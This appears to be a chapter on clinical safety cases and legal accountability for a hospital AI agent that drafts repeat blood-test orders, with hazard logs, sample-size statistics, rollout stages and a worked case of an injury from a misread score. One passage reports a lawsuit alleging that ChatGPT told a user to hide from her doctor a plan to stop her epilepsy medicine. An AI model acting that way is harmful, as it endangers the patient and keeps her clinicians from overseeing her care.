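The agent covers potassium, sodium, kidney function and blood count in adults. It can read results and create unsigned orders, but it can't sign them, cancel a test or order anything else. About 20 times a day, a repeat test is due or the agent drafts an order for one. A ward doctor reviews each draft, and the laboratory still phones dangerous results to the ward.

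The hospital's top claim is that *on this ward, with a doctor signing every draft, fewer than 1 in 1,000 repeat tests involve an error that could seriously harm a patient, and such errors are no more common than before the hospital introduced the agent.* A repeat test that was due but never done counts as an error.

| Hazard | Cause | Control | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test goes into the wrong chart | Two patients share a surname | Software takes the patient number from the open chart | Attempts to force a draft into another chart | The doctor opened the wrong chart |
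| Nobody orders a repeat the patient needs | A search fails, or the agent mentions a test without drafting it | A fixed rule lists abnormal results that have no repeat order | Comparison with a clinician's own list of repeats due | A result within the rule's limits is dangerous for this patient |
| The repeat happens too late | The draft waits unsigned | A timer alerts the nurse in charge | Time from result to blood draw, day and night | Everyone is busy with another emergency |
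| The agent relies on an old or unreliable result | A newer result arrives, or the agent misses a comment about burst cells | Software checks again at signing and displays the value, time and comment | Replayed cases with late results and burst samples | The doctor signs without reading the comment |
| The patient has needless blood tests | The agent repeats every mild abnormality | A duplicate check and a daily limit per patient | Tests per patient, before and after | Some needless tests fall within the limit |

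The clinical safety officer also has to read the rows together, because a control for one hazard can create another. A limit of three repeats a day would reduce needless tests, but it could block one that the man needs on the night his potassium reaches 6.7. When a patient reaches the limit, the software should call a doctor rather than simply refuse the test.

Several of these controls assume that doctors read the drafts. The hospital can test this assumption with planted errors, but it also needs to test the top claim directly. Suppose that a second clinician checks 3,000 repeat tests, including those that were due but never happened, and finds no serious errors remaining after sign-off, and that the ward doctors had corrected 60 drafts before signing, 4 of which contained serious errors.

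### How many clean orders are enough

If the true rate of serious errors is p and each order is independent of the others, the chance that n orders contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the hospital finds the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By the same rule, 250 safe renewals in Utah would still be consistent with about 1.2% of renewals being dangerous.

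| Orders with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Time to collect at 20 a day | Errors this rate allows at 500 orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days | 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 150 days | 1 every 2 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 4 years | 1 every 20 days |

So 3,000 orders without a serious error support the ward's claim that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one serious error every 50 days on this ward, but one every two days across a hospital where agents draft 500 orders a day, which many people would not call safe.

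One serious error in the sample would raise the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the hospital would need roughly 4,700 orders to support the same claim.

The rule also assumes that the orders are independent, but agents' failures cluster in certain cases. If the 3,000 orders came from 400 patients and each patient's orders tended to succeed or fail together, they could provide little more evidence than 400 independent orders, which would support only a failure rate below 1 in 133. The overall figure also doesn't apply to every group of patients. If only 100 of the orders were for patients on dialysis, the failure rate for those patients could still be as high as 3%.

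Another doubt is that the second clinician may have missed some serious errors. If ward doctors catch only half of serious errors, as in some earlier examples, the chance that they would catch all four is 1 in 16. They may have been lucky or especially alert to serious errors, or there may have been others that the second clinician missed too. If the second clinician finds only half of the serious errors that ward doctors miss, the 3,000 orders support a claim of "below 1 in 500". The hospital should record this doubt as a defeater and have a third clinician recheck a sample.

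### Letting the agent place the orders

Now suppose the hospital lets the agent place these orders itself. The 3,000 clean orders no longer support the top claim, because they were evidence about an agent and a doctor working together. The four serious errors that doctors corrected would have gone ahead. That rate of 1.3 per 1,000 orders is above the limit, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per 1,000.

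| Part of the case | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Context | It is now wrong, because the agent can create active orders |
| The assumption that doctors read drafts | It no longer applies, and neither do the tests with planted errors |
| Wrong chart | The control fails if the agent works through a list of patients at night, because no doctor has opened a chart |
| Missing repeat | The control survives, since sign-off could not catch a draft that didn't exist |
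| Late repeat | The risk falls, because orders no longer wait for a signature |
| Old or unreliable result | Software can still check for a newer result, but no doctor reads the laboratory's comment |
| Needless tests | The duplicate check and daily limit remain, but no doctor can delete a needless draft |

The change could still make sense for some tests. For example, the hospital might let the agent repeat potassium tests under a protocol. But even if none of the four serious errors involved potassium, the hospital couldn't use its old data to declare potassium orders safe, because it would be choosing the claim to fit the results. It should write the narrower claim first and then test it on new orders, counting every error, including those a doctor later corrects.

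### Which errors are serious

The ward's claim depends on what counts as serious. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues developed a way to rate seriousness in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised July 2026). They adapted 100 e-consults from Stanford, covering 10 specialties, and made 10 variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice. They then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular test.

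Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, where 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm and 9 means that omitting it could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The overall score weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one, and a moderate error 8 times as heavily.

| What someone follows | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| The best system's advice | 2.9% |
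| The worst system's advice | 24.6% |
| No advice, and nobody acts | 37% |

These results cover 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical references before answering. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor reviewing an agent's drafts can easily miss an omission, so the fixed rule for missing repeats may matter more to the ward's safety case than the doctor's signature.

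AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that its own clinical search tool, LiSA, had the lowest error rate. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in error rates among the four clinical tools, which as a group scored better than the top general models. But a study in Nature Medicine found that general models did better. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT scored 88.0% on realistic healthcare conversations, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool. Given these conflicting results, a hospital can't treat the fact that a tool was built for medicine as evidence that it is safe.

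Newer models have taken a different severity test, Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, in which they decide which of 900 patients need urgent attention. The penalty for missing a serious case is seven times the penalty for a needless escalation, and a negative score means the model did worse than it would have by escalating every patient. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 73.5, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 71.1, but the test could not distinguish it from the next four models. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored −116.6. These scores measure escalation decisions, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent will draft an order for the right test.

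The NOHARM percentages don't apply directly to a hospital ward either. The cases were outpatient questions, usually puzzling but not urgent. The grader, a language model, often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of harm to real patients. The hospital can still use the method by having three clinicians rate in advance how harmful each kind of ordering error would be.

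The safety case can also reuse the variants. Every model did worse when irrelevant details changed, so an agent that drafts the right test order for one version of a chart should also have to do so for ten others.

### From silent running to the whole ward

A hospital can collect much of its evidence before the agent affects anyone. In silent running, the agent works on live data, but its drafts go to a log that ward staff can't see. The British programme AI Airlock offers manufacturers something similar, including a stage that the NHS describes as testing AI devices in clinical settings, under controlled oversight, without affecting care.

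The log must contain only what the agent could have known at the time. If the ward doctor orders a repeat potassium test at 10:05 and the agent reads the chart at 10:10, it may copy her decision. The hospital also can't learn from silent running how carefully doctors will review the agent's drafts, so it has to introduce the drafts gradually.

| Stage | What the hospital learns | When to move on |
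|---|---|---|
| Silent running for a month | Which drafts are wrong or missing | Each control has worked in a test |
| Five doctors on weekdays | How doctors review drafts | They catch enough planted errors |
| The whole ward, day and night | Whether serious errors get past sign-off | 3,000 repeat tests with no serious error |
| Routine use | Whether performance changes | The hospital keeps checking a random sample |

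Stanford expanded ChatEHR in stages. Shah and colleagues report that 15 people began testing it in January 2025, more than 150 had joined by June, and the wide release followed in September.

Before each stage, the hospital should write down what would make it pause the agent. A serious error that reaches a patient should pause the agent until the clinical safety officer has investigated. For lesser errors, the hospital should set a weekly threshold. If 4% of 140 drafts a week are normally wrong, the ward can expect five or six wrong drafts and could pause the agent at 12. At the usual error rate, chance alone would trigger a pause about once in 80 weeks. If the error rate doubled, the threshold would be reached in about 44% of weeks, so the ward would typically notice within two or three weeks. With a lower threshold, the ward would notice sooner but have more false alarms.

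Someone on every shift must have the authority to switch the agent off. Staff should also practise working without it, because a rule for stopping the agent is of little use if the ward can no longer manage its own repeat tests.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) warns of "silent failure" after rollout, in which an AI system keeps running while its usefulness slowly declines. Incident reports are a poor way to detect this because staff report distinct events, not a gradual rise in late tests.

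Stanford's team monitors whether the automated tasks it has built with ChatEHR run without software errors, still produce accurate output, and deliver the intended benefit. On the ward, checking the benefit would mean checking that patients who need a repeat test get it sooner. Hospitals can also compare results with one another. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, a programme that monitors imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. When performance drops, clinical administrators can review the cases.

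### When the model changes

A new model can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well. The 3,000 clean orders are evidence about the old model, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero. This is a serious problem for a single ward, which collects only 1,800 orders per version if the supplier replaces the model every 90 days. Even if all of them are clean, they show at most that the error rate is below 1 in 600.

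The hospital can reduce the problem by asking the supplier to keep the same version for longer and give notice of changes. It can also store the 3,000 cases and run the new model on them. If the new model produces the same draft as the old one in 2,900 cases, clinicians have already judged those drafts and need to review only the other 100. Stanford similarly reruns each automated task's test set whenever the supplier updates or withdraws a model.

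Replaying old cases doesn't show how the new model will handle next winter's patients, or whether doctors will read its drafts as carefully. The new version should therefore run silently for a short period and then start with a few doctors.

A new instruction to the agent, a different laboratory catalogue or an upgrade to the record system can also void evidence. Stanford's team periodically re-extracts some of its test patients' data to check whether the record system's output has changed. At ELFT, a board reviews changes to a system along with the system's safety case and hazard log. The board must include the clinical safety officer.

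The US FDA lets device makers agree some future changes with it in advance. Yang and colleagues think this works for planned, limited changes but is less suited to unexpected shifts in the behaviour of general-purpose models.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

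The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her argument. The aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had missed serious dangers.

Defenders of safety cases reply that writers must record their doubts as defeaters. This helps, but writers who are convinced that their agent is safe may record only doubts they can easily answer. A stronger remedy is to pay somebody outside the project to argue against the case, and to let that person delay the launch. The hospital should also commit to its thresholds before it has results. Abandoning the safety case wouldn't remove the optimism, because the hospital would still be relying on assumptions, and nobody else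 could examine them.

The inquiry also found that work on the Nimrod's safety case had largely become a paperwork exercise, and health software is open to the same criticism. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for hospitals that use the company's digital consent forms, leaves the hospital's name blank but already concludes that "no further mitigation is required at this time". A hospital could use the template responsibly by checking each hazard and changing the conclusion if necessary, but it could also just add its name and file the document. NHS England's focus groups consistently considered the current means of enforcing the standards insufficient.

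A safety case is less likely to become mere paperwork if the hospital attaches a regular measurement and a stop rule to each hazard. The hospital can then check whether the safety case has ever led it to delay, restrict or redesign the agent. If it hasn't after a year, the staff are probably only maintaining a document. There seems to be no published study of whether hospitals that write safety cases for their software harm fewer patients, so the support for writing them comes mainly from reasoning and from experience in other industries.

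### Compared with care as it is now

A cautious hospital can also harm patients by waiting. Wu and colleagues make this point because every model they tested had less potential for severe harm than doing nothing. But doing nothing is the wrong comparison for a ward, where doctors already order repeat tests.

In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were modestly better in both conditions that allowed AI. Physicians often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and they still scored below the best models working alone. The study assessed only written plans, so it can't show that patients would have done better.

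The ward can estimate the harm from delay using its own records. Suppose doctors make 5 serious errors per 1,000 repeat tests without the agent and would make 1 with it. On a ward that orders 20 repeat tests a day, waiting 150 days would then lead to 12 avoidable serious errors. If the agent instead raised the rate to 9, installing it 150 days too early would cause 12 extra errors. The hospital doesn't know in advance whether the agent will help or harm, so it has good reason to start with silent running and a few doctors, which lets it learn every week while putting few patients at risk.

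The hospital should also consider simpler improvements, such as the fixed rule that lists abnormal results with no repeat order, which doesn't need a language model. If that rule alone cut serious errors from 5 to 2 per 1,000, the agent would prevent only 1 more. The hospital should install the rule first, measure the ward's error rate again, and use the new rate as the baseline for the agent.

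## Who is accountable when an agent's order causes harm

Even a hospital with a careful safety case should expect an agent to eventually contribute to a serious injury. Someone then has to answer to the patient, and the people involved may disagree about who that should be.

Suppose the man with pneumonia has a chest X-ray, and an imaging model gives it a score of 0.08 for lung tumours, which is low. The agent misreads this as 0.8 and drafts an order for a CT scan with injected dye. It writes "X-ray suggests a tumour" in the summary and leaves out the score. That morning's blood test, which shows his kidneys getting worse, is on another tab. The ward doctor has 60 drafts to review on a shift with two emergencies, and she signs this one after six seconds. The scan finds no tumour. Three days later the man's kidneys fail and he needs dialysis.

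The scan wasn't urgent. A doctor who had seen the kidney result could have waited, or ordered the scan without dye.

### Four kinds of accountability

People use the word "responsible" for at least four different things.

| Kind | The question | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame, and how much? | Anyone who judges the case, including those involved | Blame, guilt or forgiveness |
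| Professional accountability | Did a licensed person meet the standards of the profession? | A medical board or council | Retraining, restrictions or loss of a licence |
| Legal liability | Who must compensate the patient? | A court, or the parties if they settle | Damages |
| Duty to explain and repair | Who tells the patient, looks after him and prevents a repeat? | The hospital, within the law | An explanation, an apology and changes to the system |

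A party can be accountable in some of these ways and not others. For example, a developer may owe compensation under product law even if nobody there was careless, and the hospital owes the man an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for blame: the person knew or should have known about the risk, and she had enough control to prevent the harm. Both conditions come in degrees. Negligence law applies similar tests, but some product liability claims require neither condition.

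### The doctor who signed

On the simplest view, the doctor is accountable for the scan because she decided to order it when she signed the draft. The draft had no effect until she signed it, she is licensed to make decisions like this, and the patient needs at least one identifiable person to have considered his case. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards that license doctors, took this position in 2024. The UK's General Medical Council also tells doctors that they remain responsible for the decisions they make when using AI.

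The doctor had control, since she could have rejected the draft. She could also have seen the kidney result with one click, and a careful doctor checks it before ordering injected dye. But nothing on the screen showed that the score was really 0.08. She is therefore more to blame for missing the kidney result than for believing in the tumour.

The main objection is that she didn't have time to review every draft properly. If a proper check takes two minutes, 60 drafts take two hours. Reviewers also miss errors when they have more time than she did. She could have checked this draft, but she may not have been able to check all 60.

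In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst*. The effect of such laws would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. If a developer's manual tells clinicians to verify every detail before signing, almost any doctor who misses an error has departed from the intended use, and the laws would offer very little protection.

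Clinicians expect to carry the responsibility themselves. In the German interviews by Mache and colleagues, one doctor said, "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" Nurses focused more on practical concerns, since they would have to notice the mistake and step in. One pointed out that a patient would complain to the staff and not to the AI. The interviewees were mostly describing expectations of agents rather than experience with them. The interviews are evidence of what staff fear, but they can't settle who should be blamed.

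### Liability sinks and crumple zones

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about doctors. With a typical system, the clinician either accepts the recommendation or replaces it with her own decision. She can't see how the system reached it, but she is accountable for the result. The paper compares her to the driver of a Tesla. In many collisions, the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything.

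Lawton and colleagues also explain why English law tends to lead patients to sue the doctor rather than the developer. To sue a developer, the patient has to find and prove a defect in opaque software, which is slow and expensive. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The doctor's employer must also pay for her negligence under vicarious liability, which gives the patient a defendant with money. These reasons have little to do with who knew about the risk or could have prevented it.

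The employer usually pays when a doctor is sued, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that the lawsuit still harms her professionally and personally. It adds that a developer with no prospect of liability has little reason to improve its product beyond what profit requires. Lawton and colleagues point to the depression and anxiety that clinicians can suffer after harming a patient. They suspect this will be worse with AI, because a doctor who can't find out why the error happened can't learn from it.

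A better objection is that if doctors bore no responsibility for the drafts they signed, they would have less reason to read them, and sign-off would catch even fewer errors. This is a good reason to hold the doctor to what a careful colleague could have done in the time available, but not to more. The ward doctor had no authority to choose, restrict or suspend the system, and Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that a hospital can't transfer responsibility to individual pharmacists without also giving them that authority.

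### The hospital

The hospital chose the agent, accepted a review screen that hid the score, and gave one doctor 60 drafts to review. It can also spot a pattern of errors more easily than she can, because it can collect reports from every ward, while a doctor may see one misread score in a year. If the hospital had kept the agent running unchanged after staff reported two misread scores, it would meet both conditions for blame more fully than the doctor does.

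A patient can sue the hospital on two grounds. The first is vicarious liability, which requires a finding that the doctor was at fault. The second is the hospital's own negligence, for example in how it trained staff to use the agent. The second claim fits this case better, but Lawton and colleagues consider the claim against the doctor easier to establish.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says the healthcare provider is liable in most American states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He described "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI laboratories over who will control agents and be accountable for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The American Medical Association's policy would hold hospitals responsible for harmful errors when they require staff to use a particular product.

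A hospital can object that it can't inspect the language model and may have relied on the developer's test results, which is a fair defence for some errors. No reasonable test by a single hospital would have caught an agent that misreads one score in 10,000, but a few hundred old X-rays would probably have been enough to catch one that misreads one in 50. The defence doesn't cover the screen or the workload, because the hospital could have changed both without knowing anything about the model.

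The safety case could help or hurt the hospital in court. A hazard log that lists misread scores, with a control that worked in tests, is evidence that the hospital took care. If the log lists the hazard and nobody acted on it, the patient's lawyer can show that the hospital knew. Some managers may respond by recording fewer hazards, which would be bad for patients and might not help in court either, since a judge can ask what a reasonable hospital would have looked for.

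### The developer

Only the agent's developer can correct how the agent reads scores. The developer may also hear about failures from every hospital that uses the product. These are strong reasons to hold the developer responsible for the misreading, but not for the 60 drafts.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, the older product law that still applies in England and Wales, is poorly suited to AI agents. According to Lawton and colleagues, software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Act. Courts also assess a defect as of the time of supply, which leaves out later updates. A producer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

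Developers can argue that not every mistake is a defect. Every language model makes some errors, and an agent might make fewer than the doctors it assists. If each error counted as a defect, companies might withdraw products that help patients overall. This argument works best for difficult clinical judgements. It is much weaker here, because the agent miscopied a number it was given, and ordinary software could have prevented that.

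### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It includes software, even when supplied as a cloud service (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*).

The patient has to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

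Several rules make this easier to prove. Once the man presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, and reading 0.08 as 0.8 might well qualify. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

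Two other rules bear on the liability sink. The developer can't limit its liability to the patient by contract, or by showing that someone else, such as the doctor who signed, also contributed to the harm. It also remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, such as a new model.

A hospital that builds its own ordering agent might take on a developer's liability, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company or hospital that substantially modifies a product can also count as a manufacturer. The directive applies only to commercial activity, so courts may have to decide whether it covers public hospitals.

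The revised EU Product Liability Directive will change liability gradually. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An agent whose developer keeps replacing the model may soon come under the new rules. Member states also have to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and five countries, including Spain, had made no known public progress (Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

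The directive leaves negligence claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such rules, and in October the centrist parties in the European Parliament were divided over them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

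### The legal risk of following AI, and of ignoring it

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The duty is clear here, and whether the doctor breached it depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. Causation could be the hardest part to prove, because pneumonia can itself damage the kidneys, and doctors disagree about how often modern dyes do.

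Legal scholars used to worry that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI, since following unusual advice means departing from standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,808 people. Each read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either a standard or nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

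| Who judged | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated rejecting standard advice worst. They rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice similarly. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment from 2020. The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while in the United States a lay jury usually decides.

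Experiments with mock jurors found a larger penalty for radiologists who disagreed with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. The results for a missed brain bleed are below.

| What jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
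|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's workflow also affected jurors' judgments. In a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, the AI again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% decided he had failed in his duty if he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he read it both before and after (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*).

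Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that these attitudes push radiologists to agree with AI, and that patients get unnecessary tests as a result. The ward doctor faced the same pressure. If she had rejected the scan and the man had turned out to have cancer, a lawyer could have told the jury that the AI had found it. Signing the order carried legal risk too. It is not standard care to inject dye for a scan that could wait when a patient's kidneys are getting worse, and the chemotherapy experiment suggests that following nonstandard advice gives little protection.

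Real juries may behave differently, because they hear witnesses and deliberate, while these participants read a short description and answered alone. The radiology experiments also concerned missed findings, not a harmful order, and none of the experiments involved an agent that drafts orders. Hindsight may make a real trial harsher. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, jurors struggle to excuse an expert who missed it. The kidney result will likewise look obvious to anyone who reads the log afterwards.

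### How contracts move the cost

The hospital and the developer may have agreed in advance who pays damages. Suppose a court awards the man $2 million and holds the two equally responsible. Each would normally pay $1 million. If their contract caps the developer's share at one year's fees, say $200,000, the hospital pays the other $1.8 million, and the developer has less reason to correct the agent.

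Lawton and colleagues warn that a developer may also use its contracts to stop clinicians from seeking a contribution from it. Under the new EU rules, such terms can't reduce what the developer owes the patient, but they may still affect who ultimately pays. Before signing, a hospital should read any cap on the developer's liability and any promise to reimburse the developer, and compare them with what the developer alone can control.

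Insurance is another way to divide the cost. The AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, already has malpractice insurance. Anderson told Newsweek that the policy might be an early sign of technology companies accepting some of the liability, and that Utah was considering shared liability.

### Does anybody fully answer for it?

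The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and the makers and users of a learning machine can't foresee or control everything it does. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is responsible for some of the harms it causes.

Blame doesn't usually require foreseeing the exact error. A hospital can't predict which nurse will pick up the wrong vial, but it still has a duty to store dangerous drugs separately. Similarly, nobody could have predicted that the agent in the kidney case would misread this score for this patient, but developers and hospitals already know that agents sometimes misread what their tools return. They can guard against that kind of error, which removes most of the supposed gap in accountability.

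Some harm would remain even if everyone had taken more care. Suppose the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, the screen had shown the score, and the doctor had spent two minutes on the draft and still missed the problem. The man's kidneys might still have failed, and nobody would deserve much blame. Harm like this also happens in medicine without AI. Yang and colleagues point out that it is harder to tell who is responsible when harm comes from the interaction of a model's design, its local setup and the way clinicians use it.

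A patient in that position can still receive compensation if the law doesn't require proof of fault. New Zealand compensates people for many treatment injuries this way. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pay into shared insurance. A shared fund would spare the patient a long argument over who was to blame, but it would weaken the incentive to prevent errors unless companies with worse records paid more.

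### Could the agent hold the licence?

A bill in the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow an AI system to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved or cleared it. Supporters can argue that a licence would set a public standard for the agent, limit what it may prescribe, and be something the state could revoke. It would also be more honest than relying on the signature of a doctor who had six seconds to review the order.

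In a loose sense, the agent meets both conditions for blame. It had access to the kidney result, and it could have drafted nothing. But it has no money to compensate the man, and losing a licence would mean only that the hospital switches it off. A person or company would still have to pay, explain and make changes, and licensing the agent doesn't settle who that is. Lawton and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether a court should compare the agent with a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI system. And if a developer replaces the model, the state would have to decide whether the old licence covers the new model.

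### How the answer changes with the agent's access

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a simple rule. The clinician is liable when a tool assists her, because she can assess the case independently, and the developer is liable when an autonomous tool causes harm despite correct use. This rule fits poorly when an agent drafts an order for a doctor to sign. Formally, she is making her own assessment, but a heavy workload can leave her little chance to do so. The rule also leaves out the hospital, which decides whether an agent may act without a signature.

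Applying the tests of knowledge and control to the same mistaken scan gives a different division of moral responsibility.

| What the agent did | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised a scan | The largest share, since she chose the dye and the timing | A small share, for the tool it supplied | Some, for the misreading |
| Drafted the scan | A share for the kidney result she could have checked | A share for the screen, growing with the workload | A share for the misreading |
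| Ordered the scan itself | Little or none, unless she ignored a warning | A large share, for removing sign-off | A large share, especially if it promoted this use |

In many places, the law does not yet reflect this division, because the doctor and her employer are still the easiest to sue. For drafts, the doctor's share of accountability should also depend on conditions the hospital can measure, such as how many drafts she had to review and whether the screen displayed the kidney result.

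### Few cases so far

There seems to be no published court decision about a hospital agent that drafted or placed a harmful order. The known lawsuits concern chatbots that people used on their own. In July 2026, a Florida man sued OpenAI and its chief executive, claiming that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung (*OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, The News International, 2026). In another suit, the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle engineer allege that she died after following a ChatGPT plan to stop her epilepsy medicine, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor. OpenAI said its newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention (Gueta, *Don't Tell the Doctor*, ynet, 2026, in Hebrew).

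These suits may show how courts treat a developer when no clinician stood between the software and the patient, but they won't show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a doctor who signed off.

The lack of hospital cases is weak evidence that agents have done no harm. Most malpractice claims settle out of public view, and those that reach court take years. Berlin's figures for one Illinois county show that the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced. The delay was eight years for CT and four for MRI. Commercial products that draft orders have been in use for less than a year in many hospitals.

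### What to tell the patient

Patients expect their doctors to be able to explain how medical AI works and to address safety concerns, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. Doctors can't fully explain why a language model misread a number, but they can tell the patient what the software did, what they checked themselves and what the alternatives are.

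How much the doctor tells the man beforehand should depend on whether it could change his decision. For a repeat blood test, a general notice that software helps to draft orders is probably enough, and patients would soon stop paying attention if every draft were discussed separately. For the CT scan, though, the doctor should discuss the dye in any case, and she should add that the suspicion of a tumour came from software and that no radiologist had confirmed it. The man might then have asked to wait. If an agent may act without sign-off, patients should know this in advance and have an easy way to reach a person.

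Since January 2025, California has required a notice on AI-written messages to patients about their clinical information. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, which makes sense only if the provider actually reads them.

The hospital should tell the patient what happened without waiting for lawyers to settle who was at fault. In England, providers have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell a patient about a serious safety incident, apologise and explain what they know. In this case, a senior doctor should tell the man that the software misread a score, that the doctor who signed had not seen his latest kidney result, and that nobody yet knows how much the dye contributed. The explanation should include both the software's part and the hospital's, rather than blaming only the computer or only the doctor.

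The hospital also has a duty to patients who don't know that anything went wrong. An agent that misread one score has probably misread others, so staff should search the logs for other errors, including scores it read as too low. A man whose tumour score of 0.8 was read as 0.08 would not get a scan, and with no injury to complain about yet, he would have no reason to ask whether there had been a mistake.
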